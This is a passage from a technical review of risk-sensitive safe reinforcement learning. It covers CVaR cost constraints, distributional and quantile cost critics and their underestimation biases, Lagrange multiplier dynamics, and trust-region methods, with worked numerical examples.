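The tail fraction $\alpha$ and the budget $d$ have to be chosen together, because lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.1 while keeping $d=25$ makes the constraint much stricter. If a bad episode costs 100 and all others cost nothing, the average constraint ($\alpha=1$) allows bad episodes up to 25% of the time, and the CVaR constraint ($\alpha=0.1$) up to 2.5%. Comparing rewards at the same $d$ but different $\alpha$ therefore partly means comparing different tasks.

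A requirement such as "at most 2% of episodes with a cost over 25" suggests $\alpha=0.02$ and $d=25$. Constraining CVaR with these values guarantees that the requirement is met, but may rule out other policies that would also have met it. If the size of the excess matters too, CVaR is the right measure, and $\alpha$ should reflect how rare a disaster has to be before the designer stops caring about it. Very small values of $\alpha$ leave few episodes to learn from. The budget $d$ also has to be achievable. Tangri and Calliess chose a separate budget for each task, and for PointGoal it was 100, four times the usual 25.

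More caution can improve performance. When He and colleagues lowered the tail fraction from 0.9 to 0.5 and then 0.1, collisions fell from 12% to 10% and then 1.7%, and success rose from 86% to 90% and then 98.3%. In their task a collision ends the episode, so avoiding collisions helps the robot reach the goal. But in EcoAnt, where speed uses energy, the agent lost most of its reward under the constraint.

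Discounting complicates the choice of $d$. Kim, Cho and colleagues write the budget for discounted average cost as $d/(1-\gamma)$, where $d$ is the allowed cost per step. For long episodes, this is equivalent to Yang's conversion.

No single conversion factor works for a tail, because discounting changes which episodes count as the worst. At $\gamma=0.99$, an episode whose first 30 steps are unsafe has a discounted cost of 26, while a 1,000-step episode whose last 300 steps are unsafe has a discounted cost below 0.1. A critic of discounted cost puts the first episode in the tail, even though the second has ten times the undiscounted cost, which is what the budget limits.

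He and colleagues use undiscounted episode costs for $u$ and $\lambda$ but discounted costs in the critic. At the start of one of their 300-step episodes, the critic gives a cost at the last step only 5% of its full weight, so discounting plays down later violations more than the mild amount they describe. The algorithm also divides the allowance by $\gamma$ at every step to match the critic, so an unused allowance grows about twentyfold by the end. Tangri and Calliess avoid the mismatch in their experiments by not discounting costs, which is possible because their episodes have a fixed maximum length.

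## Estimating the distribution of costs

An algorithm can record the total cost of each episode, but this single number doesn't show which action was responsible. Evaluating single actions requires a distributional cost critic, a network that learns from individual steps to predict the distribution of the cost-to-go from a given state and action.

### From single steps to a whole distribution

An ordinary cost critic $Q$ learns from the Bellman equation,

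$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[c+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $c$ is the cost of the current step, $s'$ the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy picks there. The expected future cost is the cost now plus the discounted expected cost from the next state on. The distributional Bellman equation applies the same reasoning to the cost-to-go $Z$ itself, which is random:

$$Z(s,a)\overset{D}{=}c+\gamma\,Z(s',a').$$

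The $D$ means that both sides have the same distribution. For each update, the algorithm takes a stored step, draws $a'$ from the current policy and computes the critic's prediction for $s'$ and $a'$. It multiplies every cost in that predicted distribution by $\gamma$ and adds $c$. Training then moves the prediction for $s$ and $a$ towards this target.

A single target covers only one possible next state. Suppose an action leads to a state with no further cost 90% of the time, and otherwise to a state where the future cost is always 100. Ignoring discounting, each target is either 0 or 100, with no spread. But the critic has to fit all these targets with one prediction, so it learns an aleatoric spread, with a 90% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of 100.

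The target also contains the critic's own prediction for the next state. If that prediction is wrong, the error passes back through the episode, one state at a time.

### Gaussian critics

A network can't output an arbitrary distribution, so every method restricts it to some family. The simplest is the Gaussian, which needs only a mean and a variance. Yang and colleagues use it in the first version of their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), with one network for the mean $Q$ and one for the variance $V$. The mean follows the ordinary Bellman equation. The variance follows

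$$V(s,a)=c^2-Q(s,a)^2+2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s',a')]+\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s',a')+Q(s',a')^2\big].$$

If the state and action fully determine $c$, this simplifies to

$$V(s,a)=\gamma^2\big(\mathbb{E}[V(s',a')]+\mathrm{Var}[Q(s',a')]\big).$$

The variance of the future cost is the average variance from the next state onward plus the variance in expected cost between the possible next states, both discounted. The CVaR is $Q+k\sqrt{V}$, with the same Gaussian factor $k=\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))/\alpha$ as before. With a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, the CVaR is about 28 at $\alpha=0.5$ and about 37.5 at $\alpha=0.1$.

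This critic takes little computation, but it has the same errors as the formula when costs aren't Gaussian. Learning from single steps can also make the variance estimate too low. Yang and colleagues train the variance network to minimise $(\sqrt V-\sqrt{V_{\text{target}}})^2$, which is one term of a standard distance between two Gaussians. When the targets vary, the best fit for $\sqrt V$ is the average of their square roots, which can be much lower than the square root of their average.

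In the example with a 10% chance of a cost of 100, the correct standard deviation is 30. Once the critic has learned the correct mean, the variance target from a single step is 9,900 one time in ten and −100 otherwise. Suppose the program replaces the negative target with 0 before taking the square root. The average root is then about 10, a third of the correct standard deviation. At $\alpha=0.1$, the critic would predict a CVaR of about 27. The Gaussian formula gives about 63 with the correct standard deviation, and the true CVaR is 100.

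### Quantile critics

A quantile critic doesn't assume that the cost distribution has a particular shape. It outputs $N$ numbers $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, each representing an equal share of the outcomes. The number $\theta_i$ estimates the cost that a fraction $\tau_i=(i-0.5)/N$ of outcomes don't exceed, called the $\tau_i$-quantile. The average of all $N$ numbers estimates the mean cost, and the average of the highest $\alpha N$ estimates the CVaR.

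The difficulty is that no single step reveals a quantile. Quantile regression gets around this with an asymmetric loss. If $x$ is the target minus the prediction, the loss is

$$\rho_\tau(x)=x\,(\tau-\mathbf{1}[x<0]),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x<0]$ is 1 if the prediction was too high and 0 otherwise. For $\tau=0.9$, a prediction that is too low by 1 has a loss of 0.9, and one that is too high by 1 has a loss of 0.1. Each target above the prediction therefore pulls it up nine times as hard as each target below pulls it down. The forces balance when nine times as many targets lie below as above, which is exactly the 90% quantile.

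Most implementations use the quantile Huber loss, which is smooth around zero and easier to train with:

$$\rho^\kappa_\tau(x)=\big|\tau-\mathbf{1}[x<0]\big|\,\frac{L_\kappa(x)}{\kappa},\qquad L_\kappa(x)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12x^2 & \text{if } |x|\le\kappa\\ \kappa\big(|x|-\tfrac12\kappa\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Errors smaller than $\kappa$ count quadratically and larger ones linearly.

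In an example update, a critic with four quantiles predicts costs of 0, 0, 0 and 20 for the next state. The current step costs 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Multiplying the predictions by 0.9 and adding 1 gives targets of 1, 1, 1 and 19. Their mean is 5.5, and their CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$ is 19. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would have a CVaR of 15.4.

The algorithm compares each of the four predictions with each of the four targets. Suppose the top prediction, for $\tau=0.875$, is currently 10. With the plain quantile loss, the target of 19 pulls it up with a force of 0.875, and the three targets of 1 pull it down with a force of 0.125 each. The net force is 0.5 upwards, so the prediction rises to 19. For the third prediction, with $\tau=0.625$, the upward force is 0.625 and the three downward forces of 0.375 add up to 1.125, so it falls to 1.

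### Fixed fractions, random fractions and fixed costs

With fixed fractions, $N$ limits how rare an event the critic can represent. Tetteh and Fleming use 32 quantiles in one of their critics. If their fractions are evenly spaced as above, the highest is 98.4%. Suppose an accident costs 1,000 and happens 1% of the time. All 32 quantiles are then 0, so the critic predicts a CVaR of 0 at $\alpha=0.1$, while the true value is 100. The critic can still represent the accident in later states where it is more likely, but by then the agent may have fewer ways to avoid it.

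An implicit quantile network, or IQN, takes the fraction $\tau$ as an additional input and returns the corresponding quantile. During training, the algorithm draws new fractions at random for every update, so the network learns the whole curve. To estimate CVaR, the algorithm draws fractions between $1-\alpha$ and 1 and averages the predictions. At $\alpha=0.1$, one draw in ten lies above 0.99, where the rare accident is. The random draws add some noise to the estimate. Yang and colleagues use an IQN in the second version of WCSAC. They also considered a variant in which a separate network proposes the fractions. In theory, this variant approximates the distribution better, but they chose the IQN because earlier work had found that the IQN performs better in practice and has fewer settings to tune.

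For a categorical critic, the designer chooses a fixed grid of cost levels, such as 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and the network predicts a probability for each. Shifted and discounted targets rarely land on the grid, so the algorithm splits each target's probability between the two neighbouring levels. For a target of 19, 90% goes to 20 and 10% to 10. This preserves the mean but blurs the distribution slightly at every update. The designer also has to know the range of costs in advance, which is awkward for a method meant to catch unexpectedly bad outcomes, because the critic counts any cost above the top of the grid as the top value.

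### Gaussian against quantile: the SpyGame test

Yang and colleagues designed a toy problem, SpyGame, to compare their Gaussian critic with their IQN critic. An agency sends a spy on a series of missions and chooses a level of risk $a$ between 0 and 1 for each. The spy gathers information, which is the reward, and leaves traces, which are the cost. The cost of a mission is uniformly random between $0.5a$ and $1.5a$, and the reward also rises with $a$ on average.

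In the first version, Spy-Unimodal, every spy completes 100 missions and the budget is 25. The total cost is a sum of many independent costs, so it is nearly Gaussian. At a constant $a=0.25$, its mean is 25 and its standard deviation is only 0.7, so an agent can satisfy the constraint at $\alpha=0.1$ by taking about 5% less risk than a constraint on the average cost allows.

In the second version, Spy-Bimodal, the game ends after five missions unless the spy's average reward exceeds 0.15. Spies who stop then leave few traces and the others leave many, so the cost distribution has two peaks. The budget here is 15.

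Yang and colleagues trained the Gaussian and IQN critics for 30,000 steps and ran each resulting policy for 10,000 episodes. With only the mean constrained, both policies roughly met the budget in Spy-Unimodal and Spy-Bimodal. At $\alpha=0.1$, both kept the CVaR within budget in Spy-Unimodal, where the Gaussian critic's policy was more cautious. In Spy-Bimodal, the Gaussian critic's policy stayed within budget only for $\alpha$ between 0.7 and 1, and the violation grew as $\alpha$ fell. The IQN critic's policy stayed within budget at every $\alpha$, though further below it than necessary at low values.

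They attribute the failure to the shape of the distribution, since a Gaussian can underestimate the tail when the distribution has two peaks. This is probably not the whole explanation. By their reward formula, at most 22.5% of spies fail the test after mission five, so most spies belong to the high-cost peak, and the Gaussian formula then overestimates the tail. For example, if 20% of spies cost 1 and 80% cost 15, the true CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 15, but the formula gives 22. With a correct mean and variance, the agent should have been too cautious, so the networks had probably learned one or both of them badly.

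The results on Safety Gym also suggest that more than tail shape is involved. Yang and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes for each method, with a budget of 25, and measured CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$:

| Critic and training α | PointGoal: return | Mean cost | CVaR | CarButton: return | Mean cost | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 1 | 23.1 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 11.5 | 65.0 | 80.9 |
| Quantile (IQN), 1 | 15.5 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 1.4 | 24.0 | 32.3 |
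| Gaussian, 0.5 | 19.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 7.1 | 58.5 | 63.0 |
| Quantile (IQN), 0.5 | 9.2 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 0.6 | 16.0 | 20.1 |

At $\alpha=1$ both methods constrain only the mean, and the Gaussian version is the same as SAC-Lagrangian. Yet the Gaussian version's mean cost was far over budget in both tasks, while the quantile version met the budget. The quantile critic must therefore have helped in some way unrelated to the tail. Yang and colleagues also observed that the Lagrange multiplier of the Gaussian versions soon settled at a small value, as it would if the policy were already safe. The critic's estimate had fallen below the budget while the real cost was still above it.

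### How errors grow in the tail

Even a critic that is accurate on the whole can be inaccurate in the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* includes a proof of how much. Let $\delta$ be the root mean squared error of the predicted quantiles, taken over all fractions from 0 to 1. If $\hat Z$ is the predicted distribution and $Z$ the true one, then

$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat Z)\big|\le\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\alpha}}.$$

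For $\delta=2$, the error is at most 2 for the mean, 6.3 for the CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ and 20 for the CVaR at $\alpha=0.01$. If the predicted CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 25, the true CVaR could be 31. The worst case occurs when the whole error lies in the tail, for instance when the lower 90% of quantiles are exactly right and the top 10% are all too low by 6.3. Quantile critics tend towards this case because they have the least data in the tail. The bound can't be used to certify a policy during training, however, because calculating $\delta$ requires the true distribution.

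The shortage of data is most severe when the costs in the tail differ a lot in size. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address it with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about rare events. For a large class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

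$$P(\text{excess}\le x)=1-\Big(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The algorithm, EVO, has to estimate only the scale $\sigma$ and the shape $\xi$, and can use every outcome above the threshold. It then constrains a high quantile of the fitted distribution. In the reported experiments, EVO had fewer constraint violations during training than the methods it was compared with.

Two of EVO's shortcuts weaken the theoretical case for it. The theorem concerns thresholds far out in the tail, but EVO sets its threshold at the average cost. To get more data, EVO also reuses outcomes from older policies, multiplying each cost by how likely the current policy is to take the same action relative to the older one. This correction gives the right mean but not the right tail. For example, if the current policy is half as likely to take an action that led to a cost of 100, EVO records a cost of 50,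 when it should count the cost of 100 half as often.

More data helps less if the estimator distorts the tail. Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, estimate the distribution of safety costs by placing a bell curve on each observed cost and adding the curves up. They tried this with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples from a heavy-tailed distribution between 0 and 1. The CVaR estimate improved with more samples, but they caution that the gain may not be substantial. This is probably because they kept the width of the bell curves at 0.3, almost a third of the range, regardless of sample size.

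The Huber loss distorts the tail too. Where errors are smaller than $\kappa$, the loss is an asymmetric squared error, so minimising it no longer gives a quantile. The effect is negligible if costs are much larger than $\kappa$, but in these tasks they often aren't. Yang and colleagues set $\kappa=1$ in Safety Gym, where the episode budget of 25 corresponds to a discounted budget of about 2.5.

If the discounted cost is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the best fit for the 95% quantile with $\kappa=1$ is 0.68, though the true quantile is 1. The estimated CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 0.70, also too low by almost a third. The lower quantiles are too high, and the estimated mean is 0.18 instead of 0.1. The overestimated mean may partly explain why the quantile version of WCSAC was so much safer than SAC-Lagrangian when both constrained only the mean. Yang and colleagues mention a published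 correction for the bias but leave testing it to future work. Kim and colleagues avoid the bias by using the plain quantile loss.

Quantile regression is also sensitive to noise in training. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* trains its reward critics with an optimiser that adds random noise, so that the critics don't all converge to the same answer. When its cost critic used the same optimiser, the CVaR estimates became inaccurate and the agent violated its constraint, so the final algorithm uses a standard optimiser for the cost critic.

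### Why cost critics predict too little

Random errors in the critic's predictions lead to underestimated costs, because the policy favors actions with a low predicted cost. Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 20, and the critic's predictions have independent Gaussian errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the ten predictions is 12.3 on average, so if the policy picks that action, the critic underestimates its cost by an average of 7.7. The targets for earlier states then use this low prediction, and the bias accumulates.

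*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang et al., 2024) compared SAC-Lagrangian's cost predictions during training with the average discounted cost of 100 test episodes, and found severe underestimation. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) averaged over 1,000 episodes and found consistent underestimation in two on-policy algorithms across several environments. On-policy algorithms learn from fresh data, so old data in the replay buffer can't be the only cause. Wu and colleagues expect underestimation to be worse in off-policy algorithms, where predictions are less accurate to begin with.

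Reward critics have the opposite problem of overestimating, but a constant error does little harm because the policy needs only the ranking of the actions. For costs, the size of the prediction matters too. If the true cost is 30, the prediction 20 and the budget 25, an algorithm that updates its multiplier from the critic lowers $\lambda$ when it should raise it. Updating $\lambda$ from recorded episode costs avoids this error, though the critic's predictions still guide the policy.

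The problem is worse when costs are rare, because until the robot has hit a few hazards, nearly all its data has a cost of 0 and the critic nearly always predicts 0. Li and colleagues found that cost critics in navigation tasks underestimated cost early in training, and that both training and test costs were over budget during the same period. They concluded that underestimation is the main obstacle in tasks with rare costs, more so than how the agent explores.

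### Raising the prediction

The most direct remedy is to make the critic predict higher costs. COX-Q, an algorithm by Li and colleagues, does this with truncated quantile critics, which other researchers had developed to stop reward critics from overestimating returns. COX-Q trains several quantile critics, pools and sorts their quantiles, and drops the lowest few before computing the target. For reward, it drops the highest. If one critic predicts costs of 0, 0, 0 and 20 and another predicts 0, 0, 4 and 24, the pooled mean is 6, and dropping the two lowest values raises it to 8.

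Truncation raises the mean much more than the tail. In this example, the CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$ only rises from 22 to 22.7. Truncation therefore makes the critic more cautious overall but adds no information about bad outcomes. The increase also compounds, because the raised prediction becomes part of the target for the previous step. On the speed-limit tasks, COX-Q's test costs quickly fell to almost zero. On navigation tasks, Li and colleagues turned truncation off because dropping too many quantiles can hinder learning when costs and rewards are sparse. They kept the pooling, and the critic's bias still shrank towards zero over training. The other methods' critics were either too cautious or unstable.

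Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), raises the prediction only where the critic is unsure. It trains an ensemble of ordinary cost critics on the same data from different starting weights, and uses

$$Q_{\text{UCB}}=\text{mean of the critics}+k\times\text{their standard deviation}.$$

If three critics predict 15, 20 and 25, the result is 22 for $k=0.5$ and 28 for $k=2$. With a budget of 25, the action looks safe for $k=0.5$ but not for $k=2$. The extra caution is meant to fade as data accumulates and the critics' predictions converge.

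In experiments with CAL, a larger $k$ generally reduced cost in both training and testing, but too large a value limited the reward. With $k=0$ the agent violated the constraint far more often, and on two navigation tasks it never found a policy that met it. The number of critics mattered less. CAL also did well outside simulation, where it bid for advertising slots on behalf of 47,244 advertisers and its policy could change only once a week. In the fourth week it missed advertisers' targets for return on investment 17.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the other methods, and it brought in more than twice the payments of any of them.

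An ensemble is only useful if its members disagree. If none of them has trained on a collision, they may all predict a cost near 0, so their standard deviation is also near 0. This would fit what Wu and colleagues saw on PointButton2, a task with sparse costs, where the adjusted prediction did not exceed the true cost early in training. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning from sparse costs. CAL's adjustment also covers only uncertainty about the mean and doesn't describe the tail. An algorithm can account for both by training an ensemble of quantile critics and adding a margin to their CVaR. COX-Q uses an upper bound of this kind on its navigation tasks.

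### Learning more from unsafe steps

A different approach is to get more out of the few unsafe steps in the data. Gao, Ding and colleagues' method, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), keeps a memory of states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. When the agent visits a new state, MICE finds the ten most similar states in memory and adds an artificial cost that depends on how close they are. For a distance $l$, the similarity is

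$$\frac{0.001}{l^2+0.001},$$

and the artificial cost is the square root of the ten similarities added together. Before MICE rescales it, this cost is 3.2 if all ten states match exactly, 0.95 if they are at a distance of 0.1, and 0.1 at a distance of 1. A robot approaching a known hazard therefore gets a warning before it incurs any real cost.

MICE compares the critic's predictions with the discounted costs of recent episodes to keep the critic from becoming too pessimistic. It gives the artificial cost more weight if the predictions are too low and less if they are too high, and this weight shrinks over time. Gao and colleagues prove that the critic converges to the correct values, but only for problems small enough to store every value in a table. In their experiments with neural networks, the critic's bias was close to zero, and the agent violated its constraints less often than with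 the competing methods while achieving a similar return.

They also replaced the artificial cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Returns fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. A constant raises the predicted cost of every action equally, so it can't steer the agent away from a particular hazard. This suggests that MICE's benefit depends on where it adds cost.

MICE has its own limits. Its memory is empty until the agent has been unsafe at least once, although Gao and colleagues suggest filling it in advance from existing data when unsafe experience is impractical to collect. They tested MICE with on-policy algorithms and critics that estimate the mean cost. Li and colleagues think the idea could also work in off-policy learning.

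Oversampling needs no additional cost data. In each training batch for the critic, Tetteh and Fleming draw a quarter of the steps from the 10% of stored steps with the highest immediate cost. The critic then trains on collisions more often, but it learns the wrong probabilities unless the algorithm corrects for the sampling. If a bump overturns a car one time in twenty and the algorithm samples the steps where it overturns three times as often as the others, the critic learns a probability of about 14% instead of 5%. This bias may help where critics otherwise underestimate costs, but the resulting CVaR no longer estimates the true CVaR.

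Oversampling by immediate cost also misses the steps before the accident, when the agent could still have avoided it. With one-step targets, each update carries information about a collision back only one step. Kim and colleagues therefore include the actual costs of several steps in the target before using the critic's prediction for the rest. Longer targets are less biased because they rely less on the critic, but they vary more because they include more chance events. Kim and colleagues blend targets of all lengths into one distribution, reweight them to correct for the difference between the old policy and the current one, and compress the result to a fixed number of quantiles to save memory. On PointGoal, giving more weight to the long targets reduced constraint violations but also lowered the return.

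Better data for the critic doesn't guarantee a safe policy. Tetteh and Fleming combined oversampling with their 32-quantile critic on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, two tasks with many hazards. As they increased the penalty on predicted tail cost, the return fell towards zero, but the CVaR of the episode cost at $\alpha=0.1$ remained far over the budget of 25. It stayed above about 130 on PointGoal1 and between 200 and 420 on PointButton1.

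## Turning the estimated tail into a safer policy

A cost critic changes the agent's behaviour only if the algorithm weighs its predictions against reward. Most algorithms set that weight with a Lagrange multiplier. A few don't use a multiplier. At each update, they search for a better policy that stays close to the current one and within the cost budget.

### WCSAC, one round at a time

WCSAC, the algorithm with the Gaussian and quantile cost critics, uses a multiplier. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, first described its training loop, which repeats five steps:

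1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores each state, action, reward, cost and next state in the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps and updates the critics. It trains two reward critics and uses the lower of their predictions, because reward critics tend to overestimate.
3. For each state in the batch, it draws an action from the current policy and computes $\Gamma(s,a)$, the CVaR of the cost-to-go, from the cost critic.
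4. It adjusts the policy to reduce the loss below.
5. It adjusts $\lambda$, the weight on cost, and $\beta$, the weight on randomness.

The policy's loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)-Q_r(s,a)+\lambda\,\Gamma(s,a)\big].$$

SAC-Lagrangian uses the same loss, but with the expected cost $Q_c$ in place of $\Gamma$. Updating $\beta$ keeps the policy's randomness above a minimum. Yang and colleagues advise a low minimum, or none, where safety is critical, because they prefer nearly deterministic policies there.

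A two-step problem from the 2021 paper illustrates the effect of the change. At each step the agent can move, which earns a reward of 1 and costs 1, or stay, which earns and costs nothing. The budget is 1.95. An agent that moves 90% of the time has a mean cost of 1.8, which is within budget, but it exceeds the budget in the 81% of episodes where it moves twice. If the constraint instead applies to the CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$, and the agent moves with the same probability at both steps, it can move at most 69% of the time, and its mean reward falls from 1.8 to about 1.4. It still exceeds the budget in 47.5% of episodes, because the constraint limits only the average cost of the worse half of episodes.

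### Two steps of the multiplier

Leaving aside a transformation that keeps $\lambda$ positive, the multiplier follows

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\bar\Gamma-\bar d)\big),$$

where $\bar\Gamma$ is the average predicted CVaR over the batch, $\bar d$ the discounted budget and $\eta$ the learning rate. Take $\bar d=2.5$, which corresponds to the usual episode budget of 25, with $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$. Suppose a robot can take a short route past some hazards, with a predicted reward of 10 and a CVaR of 4, or a detour with a reward of 7.75 and a CVaR of 2.

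Ignoring the randomness bonus, the short route scores $10-4=6$ and the detour scores $7.75-2=5.75$, so the robot takes the short route. The short route's CVaR is 1.5 above the budget, so $\lambda$ rises to 1.15. The scores are now 5.40 and 5.45, so the robot switches to the detour. The detour's CVaR is 0.5 below the budget, so $\lambda$ falls to 1.10. The short route then scores higher again, and the cycle repeats around $\lambda=1.125$, where the two routes score the same.

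The randomness bonus makes the switch gradual, because the policy favors the better action instead of always choosing it. With $\beta=0.2$, $\lambda$ can settle at about 1.23. At that value, the robot takes the short route a quarter of the time, and the average CVaR is exactly 2.5.

But that policy may not be safe in the tail. Suppose the short route always costs 4 and the detour always costs 2. Then every outcome in the worst quarter costs 4, so the true CVaR at $\alpha=0.25$ is 4. WCSAC calculates the CVaR of each action and then averages over actions, so it leaves out the risk that comes from the policy's own choice of action at that moment. Kim and colleagues found that WCSAC's costs hardly changed between $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=0.25$ on four Safety Gym tasks, which they attribute to this averaging.

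WCSAC also averages the CVaR over states. It defines a policy as safe if the CVaR is within budget at every state the policy visits, but its single multiplier responds only to the average. If 90% of the states in the batch have a predicted CVaR of 1 and the rest have 10, the average is 1.9 and $\lambda$ falls. The batch is drawn from the replay buffer rather than from the start of episodes. Yang and colleagues argue that every visited state can count as a starting state when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, and report that the method works well in practice even when neither is true.

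### Critic or real episodes

WCSAC adjusts $\lambda$ using the critic's latest estimate, which is renewed at every update and is meant to describe the current policy. But an underestimate of the tail both misdirects the policy update and lowers $\lambda$, as probably happened with the Gaussian version.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* criticises WCSAC on this point. Its own algorithm, SL-SAC, keeps the critic's CVaR in the policy's loss but updates the multiplier from a window $W$ of recent episode costs:

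$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(W)-d)\big).$$

These are undiscounted totals, so the algorithm can compare them with $d$ directly. With the 90/10 policy in the window and $\alpha=0.1$, $\lambda$ rises, whereas using the mean cost instead would lower it. The paper proves that the CVaR never gives a weaker signal than the mean, because the worst episodes cost at least as much as the average one. This doesn't prove that the resulting policy has a better tail.

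An episode-driven multiplier can correct some of the critic's errors. For example, if the critic predicts half the true CVaR for every action, $\lambda$ can double, and the policy will be the same as with an accurate critic. But no value of $\lambda$ can steer the agent away from dangerous actions if the critic predicts the same CVaR for every action.

Feedback from real episodes is also slow. SL-SAC updates $\lambda$ at every time step, but in a task with 1,000-step episodes, a new cost total arrives only once every 1,000 updates. One high-cost episode therefore keeps pushing $\lambda$ up until that episode leaves the window. A shorter window reacts faster but contains fewer episodes from the tail. With 20 episodes and $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR is the average of only the two most costly. SL-SAC also holds $\lambda$ fixed for the first 100,000 steps, a tenth of a million-step run, so high costs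 don't increase the penalty during that time.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses real episodes more cautiously. It adds the accumulated cost to the state and, in any episode that exceeds the budget, subtracts $\lambda$ times that episode's total cost from the reward. The algorithm multiplies $\lambda$ by 0.95 if every recent episode was within budget, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

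They also prove how large the penalty has to be. For example, suppose the best unconstrained policy earns 30, the best policy that never exceeds a budget of 25 earns 10, and at most 10% of episodes may exceed the budget. A policy that exceeds it in a fraction $p$ of episodes earns at most 20 more than the policy that never does, but incurs an average penalty of at least $25\lambda p$. With $\lambda=8$, this penalty is greater than 20 whenever $p$ is above 10%, so such a policy does worse than the one that never exceeds the budget.

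Nobody knows these returns in advance, and the algorithm never raises $\lambda$, so it can't correct a starting value that is too low. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting value and lower limit for $\lambda$ may need tuning for each task. In a simulation of a car merging into traffic, their method earned slightly more reward than WCSAC at a slightly lower average cost.

### How fast the multiplier should move

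Yang and colleagues usually give the multiplier $\lambda$ a higher learning rate than the networks, because the policy doesn't become safe quickly enough when $\lambda$ changes slowly. They recommend a larger difference between the two rates for more complex and more dangerous tasks.

A high rate makes the swings in the two-route example worse. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the underlying problem to the multiplier's objective. For a fixed policy with mean cost $c$ and budget $d$, the multiplier minimises $\lambda(d-c)$, which is linear in $\lambda$, so the minimum is at zero when the cost is just below the budget and at the largest allowed value when it is just above. Small gradient steps avoid a sudden jump, but $\lambda$ and the policy can still oscillate because the policy reacts to each change in $\lambda$. The paper adds a quadratic term so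 that the best multiplier changes gradually as the cost crosses the budget.

The plain update also responds slowly to changes in cost, because $\lambda$ is a running total of past violations. If the cost is 20 over budget for ten updates and then 5 under it, $\lambda$ needs forty updates to return to its earlier value, and the policy is too cautious in the meantime. A PID controller, a standard engineering tool, reduces the delay by also using the current violation and its rate of change. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) argues that both the plain and the PID updates need retuning for each environment, and proposes a controller that estimates disturbances during training. It also warns that a large $\lambda$ can destabilise learning by forcing large changes in the policy.

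The starting value of $\lambda$ also matters, because it affects the trade-off between safe exploration and completing the task. *CSPO* (2026) found in experiments on PPO with a Lagrange multiplier that a low starting value could also make costs oscillate. Fixing $\lambda$ in advance, as Tetteh and Fleming did in their study of tails, prevents these oscillations, but then $\lambda$ can't adjust to move the cost towards the budget.

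### Limiting each change of policy

A trust-region method handles the constraint inside each policy update. It looks for a new policy $\pi'$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi'}\;J(\pi')\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi')\le\varepsilon,\qquad \rho(\pi')\le d.$$

Here $J$ is the estimated return and $\rho$ the estimated risk. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the action probabilities of the two policies differ. The limit $\varepsilon$ is necessary because the algorithm has data only from policies it has already run. It can use these data to estimate the return and risk of a slightly different policy, but the estimates get worse as the policies differ more.

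Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), published in 2017, applies this to average cost. When the states and actions are few enough to list, such methods can guarantee that each update improves the return and meets the constraint. With neural networks the guarantee is only approximate.

Kim and Oh (2023), in *TRC*, extended the approach to CVaR. They derived an upper bound on the new policy's CVaR and approximated it with a differentiable function. They report performance 1.93 times that of other safe methods, with the constraints met in all experiments. These included simulated robots and a transfer from simulation to a real wheeled robot, the Jackal. A follow-up, *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), reuses old data and calculates CVaR from the mean and mean square of the cost with the Gaussian formula. Tangri and Calliess's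 Cantelli method is also a trust-region method, and they prove worst-case bounds on how far an update can violate its constraint.

A trust-region method can get stuck at the start of training if no policy in the trust region meets the constraint. With several constraints, the simple remedy is to reduce one violation first, but this can make another worse. Suppose a policy has two adjustable parameters, $x$ and $y$, and two risks that are over their limits by 0.3 and 0.1. The first risk rises with $x$, and the second with $y-x$. Lowering $x$ by 0.3 fixes the first risk but raises the excess of the second from 0.1 to 0.4. Raising $x$ by 0.2 and lowering $y$ by 0.2 then fixes the second but puts the first over its limit again.

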